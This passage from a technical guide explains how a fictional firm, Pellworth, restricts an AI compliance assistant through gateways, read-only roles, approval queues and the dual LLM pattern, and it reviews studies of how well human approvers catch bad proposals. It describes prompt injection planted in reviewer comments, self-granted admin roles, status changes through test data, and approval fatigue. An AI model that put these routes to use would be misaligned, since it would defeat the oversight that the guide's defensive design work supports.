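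The gateway added a median of 1.5 milliseconds when it listed the tools, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. Uppala measured this on a single machine, so a busy company network would be slower. The gateway didn't refuse any permitted call. Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with the gateway, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes these changes to the different lists of tools each model saw and warns against treating them as the performance penalty of a gateway.

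Millstone and colleagues give a better idea of how much work blocking prevents. Their gateway also filters what comes back from the server, and it reduced the failure rate in their main comparison from 57.6% to 0.2%. But the share of requests that the assistants fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that drop was desirable, because the assistants had fulfilled those requests by breaking a rule. The rate of useful work done safely rose by 21.8 percentage points.

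In four of the remaining failures, the model worked out a protected value from other information and included it in its answer, even though the gateway had withheld it. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed something about the hidden rows. The experiment counted forbidden changes as well as leaks, but it left out the write controls and lasting approvals that Millstone and colleagues use in their production system. The results are therefore stronger evidence for limiting reads than for managing writes.

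In the gateway, the data's owner sets the most that any assistant may do, and whoever builds a particular assistant can only narrow those permissions. This suits a compliance team particularly well. At Pellworth, the compliance manager could rule that no assistant may edit a test. An engineer who later builds an assistant for audit season could restrict it further but couldn't restore that permission.

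### Levels of least privilege for a tool call

Uppala's gateway grants access by domain, which is too coarse for a register because an assistant with permission to use compliance tools could call all of them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should authorize each call separately, based on the action, its target and the task. Saltzer and Schroeder called this check on every call complete mediation. A credential issued at the start of a session isn't enough to authorize everything the assistant does later.

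Pellworth can apply least privilege at five levels. The table follows its permission to attach evidence from the broadest level to the narrowest.

| Level | Pellworth's rule | What gets through if the check stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The assistant may connect to the compliance platform | Every tool the platform offers |
| Tool | It may call the evidence tool | Evidence for any of the 120 controls |
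| Record | It may use the tool only on the control the analyst asked about | Replacement or removal of that control's old evidence |
| Argument | It may add a file, but not replace or archive one | Hundreds of files |
| Circumstances | It may add up to three files per session, while the test is failing | A single wrong file |

The fourth level is easy to overlook because one tool can combine harmless and harmful actions. In Drata's *MCP Server*, the tool "Update Evidence Artifacts" can add, replace, archive or restore files. A rule that permits or forbids the whole tool can't allow adding files while blocking the other three actions. Drata has another tool, with a different permission, that creates a new item with a single file, so a customer could allow that tool and block the update tool.

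No level can tell whether the file is the right one. That takes a person or a reliable automatic check.

### A read-only role or token

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it, whereas a read-only role on the server applies to every AI application, gateway or script that uses the credential. Enforcing the role also doesn't require judging the assistant's intentions, because the server only checks whether the account may write.

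Some vendors already treat read-only access as normal. StepSecurity, a security company, says its read-only key covers every tool that reads data and recommends that key as the default. Drata has read-only versions of its roles, which can view the same records as the full versions but can't create, update or delete anything.

Read-only roles have two drawbacks. First, they often permit a lot of reading. An organisation that connects its assistant through a "view-only administrator" role has blocked direct writes but may have let the assistant read most of the platform, so it still needs the limits on read scope from the previous section. Second, they also block harmless writes. Pellworth's assistant couldn't add a note with a read-only account, so Pellworth has to provide another route for the few writes it allows.

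The role applies to one credential, not to the assistant as a whole. If an analyst signs in with a read-only account in the morning and an administrator account in the afternoon, the assistant can write in the afternoon.

### How compliance products grant access

How much a customer can use this protection depends on the product. Strike Graph has the simplest arrangement. Micah explains in *Security Assistant MCP Server* that Strike Graph's connection can't create, edit or delete anything, whoever signs in. Only four roles can use the connection, and they don't include viewers or auditors.

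Vanta, by contrast, has no read-only mode as of November 2026, and no way for a customer to limit an assistant to certain tools on the server. The connection has the permissions of whoever authorised it, so the customer has to choose the right account. A View-only Admin can connect, which gives much the same protection in practice, as long as everyone remembers to use such an account.

Secureframe's connection apparently changed from read-only to allowing writes. Glama's *Secureframe MCP Server*, a third-party listing, carries an earlier description of the public beta as read-only. By August 2026, Bonnie described a hosted version that supports creating, updating and deleting records, and warned that an assistant can "change real data". A security team that had approved the read-only connection would have needed to assess the new version from scratch.

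Drata lets an administrator choose which scopes (named permissions such as "read:controls" or "update:control") to grant and set an expiry date. As with the intersection rule in the previous section, a user gets only what both the scope and their role permit. Drata advises administrators to grant write and delete scopes "deliberately". A newly added scope has no effect on existing sessions until each user reconnects and approves it.

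Probo's *Available Tools*, in a copy from March 2026, lists 129 tools and marks each as read-only or write. The write tools can mark a safeguard as implemented or record that the company accepts a risk. Decisions like accepting a risk should stay with a person.

Google Cloud's *Use the Audit Manager remote MCP server* covers a service that checks cloud systems against standards such as SOC 2. The service has a single scope, which allows both reading and writing. A customer can narrow this with a deny policy, which blocks access even if another rule permits it. The policy can depend on the caller, the tool's name and whether the tool is marked read-only.

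| Product | What an assistant may be able to change | The customer's main way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike Graph | Nothing | None needed for writes |
| Vanta | Whatever the connecting user can, except custom tests | Choose an account with a read-only role |
| Secureframe | Tests, their evidence, comments and integration data, but not control records | Choose an account with few permissions |
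| Drata | Controls, evidence, risks, vendors and staff records | Grant only reading scopes |
| Probo | Safeguards, risks, vendors, users and their roles | Block the tools marked as write |
| Google Cloud's Audit Manager | Enrolment of systems, and new audits | Deny policies |

For a team that wants an AI assistant to answer questions but not make edits, Strike Graph is the safest of these by default, and Drata gives administrators the most explicit choice. Vanta and Secureframe can be nearly as safe, but only if each person connects with a suitable account.

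Confirmation screens are a weaker safeguard. By default, ChatGPT can only search and fetch through Drata. If a user turns on developer mode, ChatGPT shows each write and asks for confirmation before making it. The confirmation is a setting in the client, so it offers no protection when someone uses a different application.

### Permissions in the data store

The data store can block writes that get past a faulty server, such as one whose search function accepts a command to edit. One option is a read replica, a copy of a database that accepts changes only from the original. If the assistant's searches run only on the replica, no search can alter the original.

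The replica copies any wrong change someone makes in the original. It also lags behind, usually by seconds but sometimes longer. If the assistant checks the contractor's account just after IT disables it, the replica might still show the account as active.

Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them until a set date. This protects evidence and history, whose loss is the hardest to repair. But it also accepts false files, and mistakes can't be removed before that date. If someone uploads a screenshot that shows salaries, Pellworth may be unable to remove it for years, which could conflict with its duties under privacy law.

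Pellworth can't set permissions inside its compliance platform's database, because the vendor runs it. But Pellworth can export the evidence and change history every night to its own write-once storage, through an account the assistant can't use. Pellworth could then find a wrong edit by comparing the platform with the copy, and restore the earlier version, though the copy wouldn't prevent the edit.

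### Hidden write paths

Blocking every tool with "update" in its name doesn't guarantee that the register stays the same, because some tools that seem only to read have side effects. For example, when Google's assistant runs an audit, it saves a report and evidence in a storage area that the user names. If Pellworth's ticket system emailed links that approve a request when opened, a tool that only fetches web pages could approve one. A read-only mark is only the vendor's description of a tool, so Pellworth should try each tool on a test copy and see what changes.

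A more serious risk is that an assistant could change the data that the register imports. Secureframe's tools can only read control records, but the assistant can create and update tests, attach evidence to them, and publish data through a custom integration. One of Bonnie's example requests is to change a test's status. Secureframe's *Tests Page details feature sets* defines a control as operating properly when all its tests pass, so an assistant could turn a failing control into a healthy one without writing to the control record.

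Other products calculate status in similar ways. AWS's *Evaluating compliance status and control status* describes how the service works out a control's status from individual findings. The service also marks a finding as resolved when it passes. Hyperproof, another compliance platform, can tie a control's testing status to automated tests, according to *Control maintenance testing*.

The source can be several steps away. Datadog can forward logs to Drata as compliance evidence, and it recommends a read-only role for that connection. This role stops the connection from changing anything in Datadog, but it doesn't stop an assistant that can edit what Datadog collects. Staff records are another such source, because many tests check only current staff. Drata's examples of what users can ask for include marking someone as out of scope, with a reason. If the tests skip people marked this way,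 one edit to a staff record could make a failing test pass.

To find these paths, Pellworth can trace each status in the register back to the data the platform calculates it from, then check where that data comes from and who can change it there. The assistant should have no write access anywhere along the chain.

The right to edit roles is a third hidden way to gain write access. Probo has a tool that changes a user's role, and its example sets someone to ADMIN. An assistant with only this write tool could give its own user every other permission. Enrolling a whole organisation in Google's Audit Manager is a routine task, but the account that does it needs a similar right, permission to set the organisation's access policy. An administrator should do the enrolment once, with a different account from the one the assistant uses.

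Finally, permissions can combine across several assistants. An earlier section described an assistant that could close the contractor's removal request and then attach the closed request as proof. Splitting these permissions between two assistants doesn't solve the problem if the second one reads the first one's tickets and relies on them.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such combinations. It arranges a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it, and individual systems at the ends. The distance between two systems depends on how far down the tree their smallest shared unit is:

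distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that unit, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the systems. Two highly sensitive systems in the same department have a distance of 2 × 2^−3, or 0.25. If they have only the company in common, the distance is 2 × 2^−1, or 1.

One assistant can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared record, Parisel uses the greatest distance between anything the first assistant can write and anything the second can read. If this distance is at or above a threshold the company has chosen, the analysis counts the second assistant's powers as within the first one's reach.

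Suppose Pellworth sets the threshold at 0.5. Its IT assistant writes tickets, and its compliance assistant reads those tickets as well as highly sensitive records in another department. The distance is 1, so Pellworth should examine the pair, even though each assistant's permissions look reasonable alone. The method doesn't show that one assistant has misled another, and its results depend on a threshold that each company has to choose.

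### The calls Pellworth allows and refuses

Pellworth relies on three of the five enforcement points: a gateway, a read-only role and write-once storage. It also keeps a short instruction in the prompt, mainly to reduce pointless calls. The assistant reads the compliance platform through an account with a read-only role. It writes through a small service with its own credential, which the assistant never receives. The service has four functions: add a note, add evidence, rerun a test, and submit a proposal to the approval queue. A gateway checks every call to the platform, the SIEM and this service. The nightly copy in write-once storage is the backup if these controls fail.

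| Call | Result | What allows or refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the access review control and its failing test | Allowed | Read-only account |
| Search sign-ins to the contractor's account since 14 August | Allowed, up to 50 rows | Gateway and saved query |
| Search the sign-ins of an employee nobody has flagged | Refused | Gateway, because the account is outside the task |
| Add a note about the sign-in on 3 September | Allowed, with an AI label | Write service |
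| Attach IT's proof of removal, once it exists | Allowed, but doesn't count until a person accepts it | Write service |
| Replace last quarter's evidence | Refused | Write service has no such function |
| Rerun the failing test | Allowed | Write service |
| Remove the payroll database from the test | Refused | Gateway, then the read-only account |
| Set the control's status to "OK" | Refused | Gateway, then the read-only account |
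| Mark the third-quarter review complete | Refused | Gateway, then the read-only account |
| Close the contractor's removal request | Refused | Assistant has no account in the ticket system |
| Mark the contractor as out of scope in the staff records | Refused | Assistant has no account in the staff system |
| Give the assistant's account an administrator role | Refused | Gateway, then the read-only account |
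| Propose a new owner for the control | Allowed, with no effect until a person approves it | Write service |

Most of the refusals that protect the register have a second barrier. If a mistake in the gateway's rules lets "update test" through, the platform still refuses it because the account can't write. The write service lacks this second barrier because its credential can change records. If a fault in "add evidence" let the assistant overwrite a file, the overwrite would succeed, and Pellworth would have only the nightly copy to restore from. The service's four functions are therefore the part of the arrangement that most needs a second engineer's review before anyone connects the assistant.

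## Letting the assistant draft records through an approval queue

The fourth function of Pellworth's write service submits a proposal for a change that the assistant may draft but not make. The proposal waits in the approval queue and has no effect until a person with authority approves it.

An organisation has to build or buy this queue. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI tools, notes that under the Model Context Protocol, applications should let a person deny operations, but the protocol doesn't prescribe an approval process.

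### From draft to official record

At Pellworth, a proposal goes through six steps:

1. The assistant calls a "propose change" tool and names the record, the fields, the new values and the evidence. This tool can write only to the queue.
2. Software checks the draft. Every field must be on a permitted list, every value must have the right format, and the assistant must have read the latest version of the record. The software copies the old values from the register itself, in case the assistant got them wrong.
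3. The software stores the proposal with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its content.
4. Someone other than the requester accepts or rejects it. The decision applies only to the content with that hash.
5. A separate program, the apply service, repeats the checks and makes exactly the approved change. It has its own credential, and the assistant can't call it.
6. The platform saves the result as a new version. The history keeps the old version too, along with the proposal and the names of the requester and approver.

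Microsoft's *Building an operations assistant on Azure that waits for approval* (2026) describes a working sample of a similar process. Its assistant answers questions about computer operations and can propose opening an incident ticket. When the model calls the ticket tool, the software stores the title, summary and severity under a new ID and shows the user a preview, without opening a ticket yet. It rejects unexpected fields, limits the length of the text and accepts only five severity levels. If the user confirms, the server opens the ticket from its stored copy and ignores any version the browser sends back. The sample used a mock ticket system.

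In that sample, the person who requests the ticket also confirms it. This is reasonable during an outage, when a delay is harmful and a mistaken ticket is easy to close. Microsoft adds that riskier changes may need a second person's approval. Changing the result of a control is one of those riskier changes.

The assistant also needs to be told that a queued change hasn't been made yet. When TrueFoundry's gateway holds a call for approval, the caller receives a successful result even though the tool hasn't run, so an assistant could easily tell the analyst that the change is complete. Pellworth's tool instead replies with "pending, nothing has changed".

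### The proposal for the access review

Because the status "needs evidence" can also mean missing proof, Pellworth keeps a separate field for each quarter's result, which can be "not assessed", "effective" or "ineffective". On 1 October the assistant finds that the contractor's account still works and that someone used it after the contractor left. It drafts this proposal:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
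| Proposal ID | P-0318 |
| Target | Control record "quarterly access review", version 12 |
| Third-quarter result | Old: "not assessed". New: "ineffective" |
| Reason | Old: empty. New: "access removal overdue" |
| Account used after leaving date | Old: empty. New: "yes" |
| Evidence from the compliance platform | Third-quarter access review, version 4, with the removal request open |
| Evidence from the SIEM | Sign-in entry of 3 September; search of account changes from 14 August to 1 October, with complete logs and no entry disabling the account |
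| Requesting user | The analyst, by employee number |
| Assistant | Compliance assistant, configuration 7, with the model's exact version |
| Who may approve | Compliance manager or deputy, but never the requesting user |
| Created | 1 October 2026, 10:40 |
| Expires | 8 October 2026, 10:40 |
| Hash | SHA-256, beginning 5e1b90c7 |

SHA-256 is a standard formula for calculating hashes. Changing a single character of the proposal would produce a completely different hash. Pellworth calculates the hash from everything else in the table, so nobody can swap the evidence or extend the deadline without changing the hash.

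The evidence links open the original records. The approver can then read the sign-in entry itself instead of the assistant's description of it.

The expiry date stops an old finding from entering the register months later, but it also lets people keep a bad result out of the register by ignoring it. If the compliance manager ignores this proposal for a week, the third-quarter result will still be "not assessed". Pellworth therefore sends any expired proposal that reports a failing control to the head of security.

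### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, an assistant that has read the sign-in log, an untrusted source, may not edit the register. Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper describes a model, based on business practice, that still allows a finding from such a source to become an official record. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a meeting held that October in response to the paper.

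The model uses four main terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data that the organisation must keep correct | A control record |
| Unconstrained data item | Any other data, such as text someone types at a keyboard | A log entry, or the assistant's draft |
| Transformation procedure | A program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another | The checks and the apply service |
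| Integrity verification procedure | A check that constrained data is valid now | A nightly search for register changes that have no recorded approval |

Only transformation procedures may change constrained data, and people must first examine each procedure and certify that it keeps the data valid. The system then enforces the rules each time someone runs a procedure, by identifying the user and checking that they may run it on that data.

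Under one rule for untrusted input, a procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either make a valid change or reject the input, for every possible input.

Nobody could certify a language model to that standard, because it may produce different drafts from the same log entry, and text planted by a stranger may change what it writes. Pellworth therefore keeps the model outside the certified procedure and treats its draft like text a person typed into a form. The checks and the apply service are ordinary code, short enough for an engineer to read in full.

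That code can confirm that "ineffective" is a permitted value, but not that the access review was ineffective. Clark and Wilson call a record's agreement with the outside world external consistency, and they rely on separation of duties to maintain it. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A payment for goods that never arrived would then need several people to cooperate or make matching mistakes. Pellworth's approver provides a similar check only if they look at the evidence as well as the draft.

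The model also requires every transformation procedure to record enough in an append-only log for someone to reconstruct each change. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, so the engineer who reviews Pellworth's apply service can't approve proposals.

### One model reads and another drafts

If planted text can shape the draft, the approver is the only protection against it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to restrict what such text can do. The most useful one here is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing that text.

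At Pellworth, the quarantined model is the reader and the privileged model is the drafter. The drafter sees approved policies, the control record, the test result and a few typed values, which are values that must fit a fixed format:

| Typed value | What it may contain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the delay | "nobody assigned", "waiting for an answer", "disputed", "technical fault" or "not stated" | The reader, from reviewers' comments |
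| State of the removal request | "open", "done" or "refused" | The platform's own field |
| Successful sign-ins after the leaving date | A whole number | The log search |
| Date of the latest sign-in | A date within the period searched | The log search |
| Log coverage | "complete" or "incomplete" | The table of log deliveries |

Ordinary software rejects anything else. Only the first value needs a language model, because the others already exist as separate fields or counts.

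Suppose one of the reviewers' comments quotes an email from the contractor that contains an order to mark the control effective. The reader might try to obey, but "mark the control effective" isn't one of its five permitted answers, so the worst it can do is choose the wrong reason for the delay.

Pellworth also runs the reader separately on each comment, so the email can't affect how the reader interprets the other comments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern. In their example, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't change the result for another file.

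False values still get through. In a similar design for screening job applicants, a deceptive CV could make the model reading it report too many years of experience. Pellworth therefore takes the number of sign-ins from the log search instead of having a model count them.

Allowing free text in proposals would undo much of the protection. In one version of the dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model writes text that the privileged model can move around by name but can't read, and ordinary software inserts the text at the end. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could still tamper with an email drafted this way and send instructions to the user's coworkers. In a proposal, text produced this way would reach the approver.

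A length limit helps less than a fixed list of answers. One suggestion for coding assistants is to limit the names of functions in outside code to 30 characters, which would still leave enough room for "approved by security team".

The split also loses useful information. Suppose another comment explains that IT left the account alone because it also runs the nightly payroll export. This may be the most important fact in the case, but the reader can only return "waiting for an answer", so the drafter never receives the reason. The approver will find it only by opening the access review. Pellworth can add "account used by another system" to the list, but only after somebody notices that the option is missing.

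Some jobs don't fit this design. An assistant that receives only a few dates and categories can't rewrite a policy in response to staff comments. Pellworth lets the assistant draft policy text only from approved documents, and a person has to add anything that comes from the comments.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their patterns with reasoning about ten applications, not with measured attack rates. The protection follows from the design, as the 0% result in Uppala's gateway experiment did, and depends on similar conditions. It disappears if someone gives the drafter a tool that returns raw log text.

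### Changes before and after approval

The apply service makes a change only if all of these are true:

- record's current version = version in the proposal
- hash of the stored proposal = hash the approver accepted
- approver ≠ requesting user
- current time < expiry time
- nobody has applied this proposal ID before

The first condition deals with a record that someone edits while the proposal waits. If the control owner changes the wording of the access review control on 2 October, the record becomes version 13. The proposal refers to version 12, so the apply service rejects it and the assistant has to draft it again. The service checks the version of the whole record, which is less convenient than comparing only the three fields that the proposal changes, because the owner might have changed which systems the control covers. "Ineffective" could then be wrong even though nobody had touched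 that field.

Evidence can change without affecting the control record. If IT disables the account on 2 October, the access review moves to version 5 but the control record stays at version 12. The third-quarter result would still be right, because the removal missed the deadline, but the approver should know that the account has been disabled. Pellworth's software compares the evidence versions too and prompts the approver to decide again if any have changed.

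A compliance platform may not support conditional updates such as "update this record only if it is still version 12". The apply service then has to check the version and make the change in two steps, and somebody could edit the record in between, though the gap may last less than a second. Pellworth can't eliminate that gap, but the apply service reads the record again after the change and reports any unexpected version.

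The second condition detects edits made after approval. If somebody changes "ineffective" to "effective" in the queue's database after the compliance manager approves P-0318, the hash no longer matches and the apply service rejects the change. But a person who can edit both the proposal and the stored decision could calculate a new hash and replace the old one. Pellworth's approval page therefore signs each decision with a key kept outside that database. According to Microsoft's article, its sample has neither signed proposals nor expiry dates.

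The same approval can be submitted twice if an approver double-clicks, or if the connection fails after a change has gone through and the request is retried. Microsoft's sample uses the proposal's ID to recognise a repeat and returns the original result. The version check would also stop a repeated edit to an existing record. A new record has no earlier version to compare, so without the ID Pellworth could end up with two identical exceptions.

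If an approved change turns out to be wrong, someone proposes restoring the old values. For example, if version 13 contains a mistake, restoring the contents of version 12 creates version 14, and version 13 stays in the history.

### Who approves, and how many changes at once

Checking that the requester and approver are different people works only if the system records the analyst who asked for the change as the requester. If it records the assistant instead, the analyst can approve their own change. Pellworth's gateway adds the analyst's employee number to each proposal, and the assistant can't alter it. The number identifies the person rather than the account because the head of security has both an ordinary account and an administrator account, and could otherwise use one to approve a request made from the other.

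Nobody is signed in when the nightly check runs, so Pellworth treats the person who set it up as the requester. This choice is slightly arbitrary, but it stops that person from approving anything the check produces.

Approving proposals in batches also risks letting a harmful change through. After a reorganisation, an assistant might submit 40 proposals, 39 that correct a department name and one that removes the payroll database from the access review test. If the approver opens five at random and accepts the rest unread, the chance of seeing the harmful one is 12.5%.

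Pellworth allows batch approval only when every proposal changes the same field and that field can't affect a control's result. Every other proposal needs its own decision. Software, rather than the model, sorts the proposals by the fields they change, because planted text could cause the model to describe a dangerous change as routine.

A harmful change can also be split across proposals that each look like ordinary maintenance. For example, one proposal might add a new test covering five systems, and another, two days later, might retire the old test covering six, leaving the payroll database untested. The approval page therefore shows all recent and waiting proposals for the same control together, though the approver still has to notice that a system is missing.

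### Text that reaches the approver, the next assistant or an auditor

Opening a proposal can be dangerous if the approval page displays formatted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite attacks in which a chatbot's answer includes an image, and the browser sends private data to the attacker when it loads the image. They also mention hidden characters that an untrained reader won't see but a model can read. Pellworth's approval page shows only plain text, never loads images, and rejects proposals that contain hidden characters.

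Those measures don't protect against a plausible lie written in ordinary words, such as "the security team approved this sign-in". Pellworth keeps such claims out of proposals by giving the assistant no free-text field for anything it found in logs or comments. The approval page builds its explanation from the typed values instead: "Access removal is overdue, and someone used the account after the leaving date."

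If a later assistant searches the register for earlier findings and the results include waiting proposals, it may treat an unapproved draft as fact, so Pellworth's search tool can't reach the queue. An assistant that needs to avoid duplicates can ask only whether a proposal for a particular control is already waiting, and it gets a yes or no.

The safest way to keep drafts out of official exports is to store them in a separate database. The account that produces Pellworth's exports has no access to the queue's database. If a system instead stores drafts and approved records together and marks each one with a status, somebody writing a new report could forget to filter out the drafts. An auditor could then receive "ineffective" as an official result before anyone had decided it.

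### RiskReady

RiskReady is an open-source compliance platform designed around human approval. Its developer, Daniel Minda, promises in a launch announcement, *RiskReady Community Edition*: "Every mutation queues for human review. No exceptions." A mutation here means any change to the data.

*RiskReady* (danielminda7, 2026), a longer description, says that nine MCP servers give Anthropic's model Claude 254 tools for working with risks, controls, policies, incidents, audits and evidence. The table's left column lists the developer's claims, and the right column lists what a customer should check in the code or on a test copy.

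| Developer's claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every AI change waits for a person, including in scheduled runs and autonomous workflows | Whether any tool can write to the database by another route |
| Nothing approves changes automatically | Whether the person who asked for a change may approve it |
| Each proposed change has one of four severity levels | Whether fixed rules or the model chooses the level |
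| Each user has a separate key with permissions for individual tools | Whether a key the AI uses can also approve proposals |
| Security scores of 8.9 out of 10 for a remote connection, 8.1 for the web application and 2.3 for a direct connection | Whether the queue still works over the direct connection |

The scores come from the project's own security audit. The direct connection is meant for local development, which may explain the 2.3, but "no exceptions" should cover that connection too. A simpler danger is that the installation instructions publish the demonstration account's password, so a stranger could approve proposals if a company forgets to change it.

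RiskReady can also have a "council" of six specialised agents analyse a question, and one of them combines the results into a report. The agents all run on Claude and could make the same mistake, so their agreement isn't a substitute for a second person.

Other compliance products are marketed as letting agents change records directly. IBM advertises an MCP server for OpenPages that lets agents create, query and update records. SourcePulse's *probo by getprobo* counts more than 270 Probo tools that give agents direct read and write access, compared with 129 in the March list. RiskReady's default is much better suited to a control register than either of these, if the software does what its developer says.

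### What can skip the queue

Sending every update through the queue creates more review work. In the earlier example of 500 updates a month, 480 were notes and 20 were changes to statuses, tests or exceptions. If all 500 needed approval, someone would have to review about 25 proposals every working day, which would take 100 minutes at four minutes each. If only the 20 more serious changes needed approval, there would be about one a day, and the reviewer would probably read it more carefully than if there were 25.

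AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions into three groups. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The gateway enforces these groups, so the agent can't reclassify its own request.

At Pellworth, private notes and scratch reports belong in the first group. A private note might list the tickets an analyst wants to check tomorrow. A scratch report might be a table of overdue access reviews that the assistant can produce again at any time. They can skip the queue because they meet four conditions:

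- Only the person who asked for them can see them.
- The platform ignores them when it works out a control's status.
- No export includes them, and no other assistant session can read them.
- The system deletes them after 30 days.

A wrong scratch report can still mislead the analyst who reads it, just as a wrong chat answer can. Requiring approval wouldn't be a sensible remedy, since the analyst could ask the same question without saving the result.

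A scratch report loses its exemption when somebody wants to use it officially. If the analyst attaches the table of overdue reviews to a control, another person has to accept it, as with any other evidence from the assistant.

Labelled notes in a control record belong in AWS's middle group because they aren't private. Pellworth notifies the control's owner each time the assistant adds one, and the owner can remove an incorrect note.

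## How well reviewers catch bad proposals

Pellworth's approval queue stops the assistant from changing a control's result by itself, but a wrong proposal still reaches the register if the approver misses the mistake. Several recent experiments have measured how often people notice mistakes.

### Anthropic's test of manual approval

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or edits files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Anthropic worries about approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

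To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a second model called a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

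Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may well read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they would write the code another way rather than because they think it is dangerous.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file would not have harmed them. They judged coding commands rather than control records. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

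Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids an artificial setting, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

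### Other studies of people checking AI work

Independent researchers have recorded higher catch rates than 13.6%, though their reviewers still let many bad items through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The figure is 32% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them approved and many travellers would welcome.

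*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 proposals, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the malicious proposals, while those with the most helpful display of the evidence approved 24%.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used the task closest to audit work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the wrong figures. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about what to count.

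A proposal about a control can contain two kinds of error. An approver can catch a wrong leaving date by comparing it with the staff record. But the approver has to know the policy to notice that a rating of "ineffective" is wrong because an approved exception had extended the deadline.

| Study | How common bad items were | Share of bad items that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 86% |
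| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 24% to 55%, depending on the display |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 figures that counted | 18% to 69%, depending on the error |

The studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap between their results, but the share of bad items matters for an approval queue. Bad items were very common in the three independent studies, and someone who has just found two problems in five proposals will probably check the sixth carefully. Reviewers don't get that reminder to be careful in a queue where one proposal in 100 is bad, so Anthropic's test is the closer match.

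Experts working in their own field may do better than paid testers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias (accepting a machine's answer too readily) when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the 7% isn't directly comparable with the 86%.

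People also discount correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and US military cadets both did this more often than they accepted wrong advice, which the public followed in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. An approver at Pellworth who discounted a correct proposal would leave the failed access review marked "not assessed".

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people to spot phishing emails or network intrusions, with a model's help either first or later. The help raised the share of intrusions they detected from 59% to 75%. But in eight cases across the two tasks, someone gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. In the phishing task, people were more likely to follow advice that sounded certain. The participants weren't professional analysts and the models are now old, but the finding is another reason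 for Pellworth to keep the assistant's wording off its approval page.

### Two bad proposals among 200

Suppose a company much larger than Pellworth receives 200 proposals a week and 2 of them are bad. If its reviewers catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the number of bad proposals that reach the register each week is:

2 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.73

That makes about 90 a year. If an automated check first blocks 89% of bad proposals, the number falls to:

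2 × 0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 0.19

or about 10 a year.

The second calculation multiplies the two miss rates. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a reviewer is as likely to catch a proposal the check missed as any other bad proposal. They often aren't independent, because a plausible reason and complete-looking evidence can get a bad proposal past the check and will also help it get past a reviewer.

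Anthropic's counts allow a test of this assumption. Testers had blocked 137 (14.6%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that it allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both, which is 10.4% of all 1,053, compared with the 9.5% expected if the testers and the classifier missed commands independently.

| Arrangement | Bad proposals approved per week | Per year |
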